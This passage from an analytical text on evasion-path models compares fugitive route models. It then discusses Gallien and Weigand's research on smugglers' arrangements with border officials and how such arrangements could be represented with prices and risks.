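The random walk was a poor guide almost everywhere because random walkers rarely got far from the scene of the crime, so positions planned for them were too close to it. When the police didn't know which kind of fugitive they were chasing, positions computed from all the cool and hot routes together were reliable, but not clearly better than the rest.

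Differences between fugitives mattered little where every escape used one of a few roads, and the same was true of differences in how much attackers knew about the sensors. But the experiment compares the models only with one another, so positions that worked against every model might still fail against a real fugitive who behaves like none of them.

### Smugglers with an arrangement

All these models assume that the attacker wants to avoid the authorities. Gallien and Weigand (2021) argue in *Channeling Contraband* that many smugglers don't. Between 2014 and 2018, they conducted more than 350 interviews with smugglers, officials and others in nine borderlands in North Africa and Southeast Asia. In all nine, most smuggling went through or close to places the state controls tightly, including official border crossings.

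The border between Tunisia and Libya runs more than 400 kilometres through desert, lakes and mountains, where it is easy to hide, but most smugglers used the two official crossings. Officials there let people bring in small amounts of petrol or a few carpets free and charged a fixed fee for larger loads. On the border between Thailand and Malaysia, small boats carried T-shirts, cooking oil and some drugs between warehouses on opposite banks of the Golok River, within sight of the security forces. The owners paid a regular fee.

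Gallien and Weigand sort the dealings between smugglers and states into six types. A route model can represent most of them if it includes prices as well as risks.

| Type | What happens | In a route model |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine enforcement | Officials try to stop smugglers, who try to evade them | The basic model |
| Toleration | Officials let certain goods or small amounts through | An arc with no risk for some loads |
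| Flat rate | Smugglers pay a fixed, regular fee | An arc with no risk and a known price |
| Cat and mouse | Smugglers evade, and those caught pay a customary bribe | A fine for detection, after which the journey continues |
| Petty corruption | Individual officers take bribes of unpredictable size | An arc with an uncertain price |
| State as smuggler | Senior officials run the trade and stop only their rivals | No simple equivalent |

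The fourth type works like the fare evader's fine. Suppose a trip through the desert costs a smuggler $200 in fuel and wear, plus a 30 per cent chance of having to pay a $400 bribe. The expected cost is $320, so officials at the crossing can charge up to $320 before a smuggler who cares only about the average cost prefers the desert. If the government builds a fence that adds $150 to the desert trip, the officials can charge up to $470. Gallien and Weigand also conclude, without the arithmetic, that walls and fences between crossings are likely to increase corruption at the crossings, an effect that counts as displacement in a model with prices.

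The basic model also does well in some of Gallien and Weigand's cases. Smugglers of drugs and weapons on the Tunisian border faced real enforcement everywhere, and they went around the crossings because evasion was easier there than at the crossings themselves. Gallien and Weigand also suggest that professional smugglers avoid petty corruption because they can't plan for its costs, so a model would need to penalise unpredictable costs as well as high ones.

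Arrangements are harder to model on the defender's side. A scanner at a crossing reduces the chance of getting through only if the officers act on what it finds. A truck covered by a flat fee is as likely to pass with the scanner as without it, so the model would overstate the scanner's effect. Most evasion-path models also treat the government that buys the scanner and the officer who operates it as a single player, although their interests differ, and where senior officials run the trade, the defender in the model is one of the smugglers.

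Arrangements also change, and a model that takes the prices as given can't predict when. Gallien and Weigand saw little violence in everyday smuggling and suggest that violence comes mainly when one arrangement replaces another. This fits the surge in killings after narrow PAN victories in Mexico. Dell notes that municipal police often help traffickers by watching who passes through town. A new mayor with a new police chief could therefore end traffickers' protection as well as raise their risk of detection, and the model would treat the municipality as closed in either case.

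Gallien and Weigand's interviews also have a selection problem. They chose borderlands where they could get access, and they report that it was easier to talk to smugglers whom officials already tolerated. Smugglers who rely on never being noticed are the least likely to give interviews or appear in arrest records. The interviews show that arrangements with officials are common, but they can't establish what share of all smuggling depends on them. Some of the trade they describe, such as that between Morocco and the Spanish enclaves of Ceuta and Melilla, had also largely collapsed by the time of publication.
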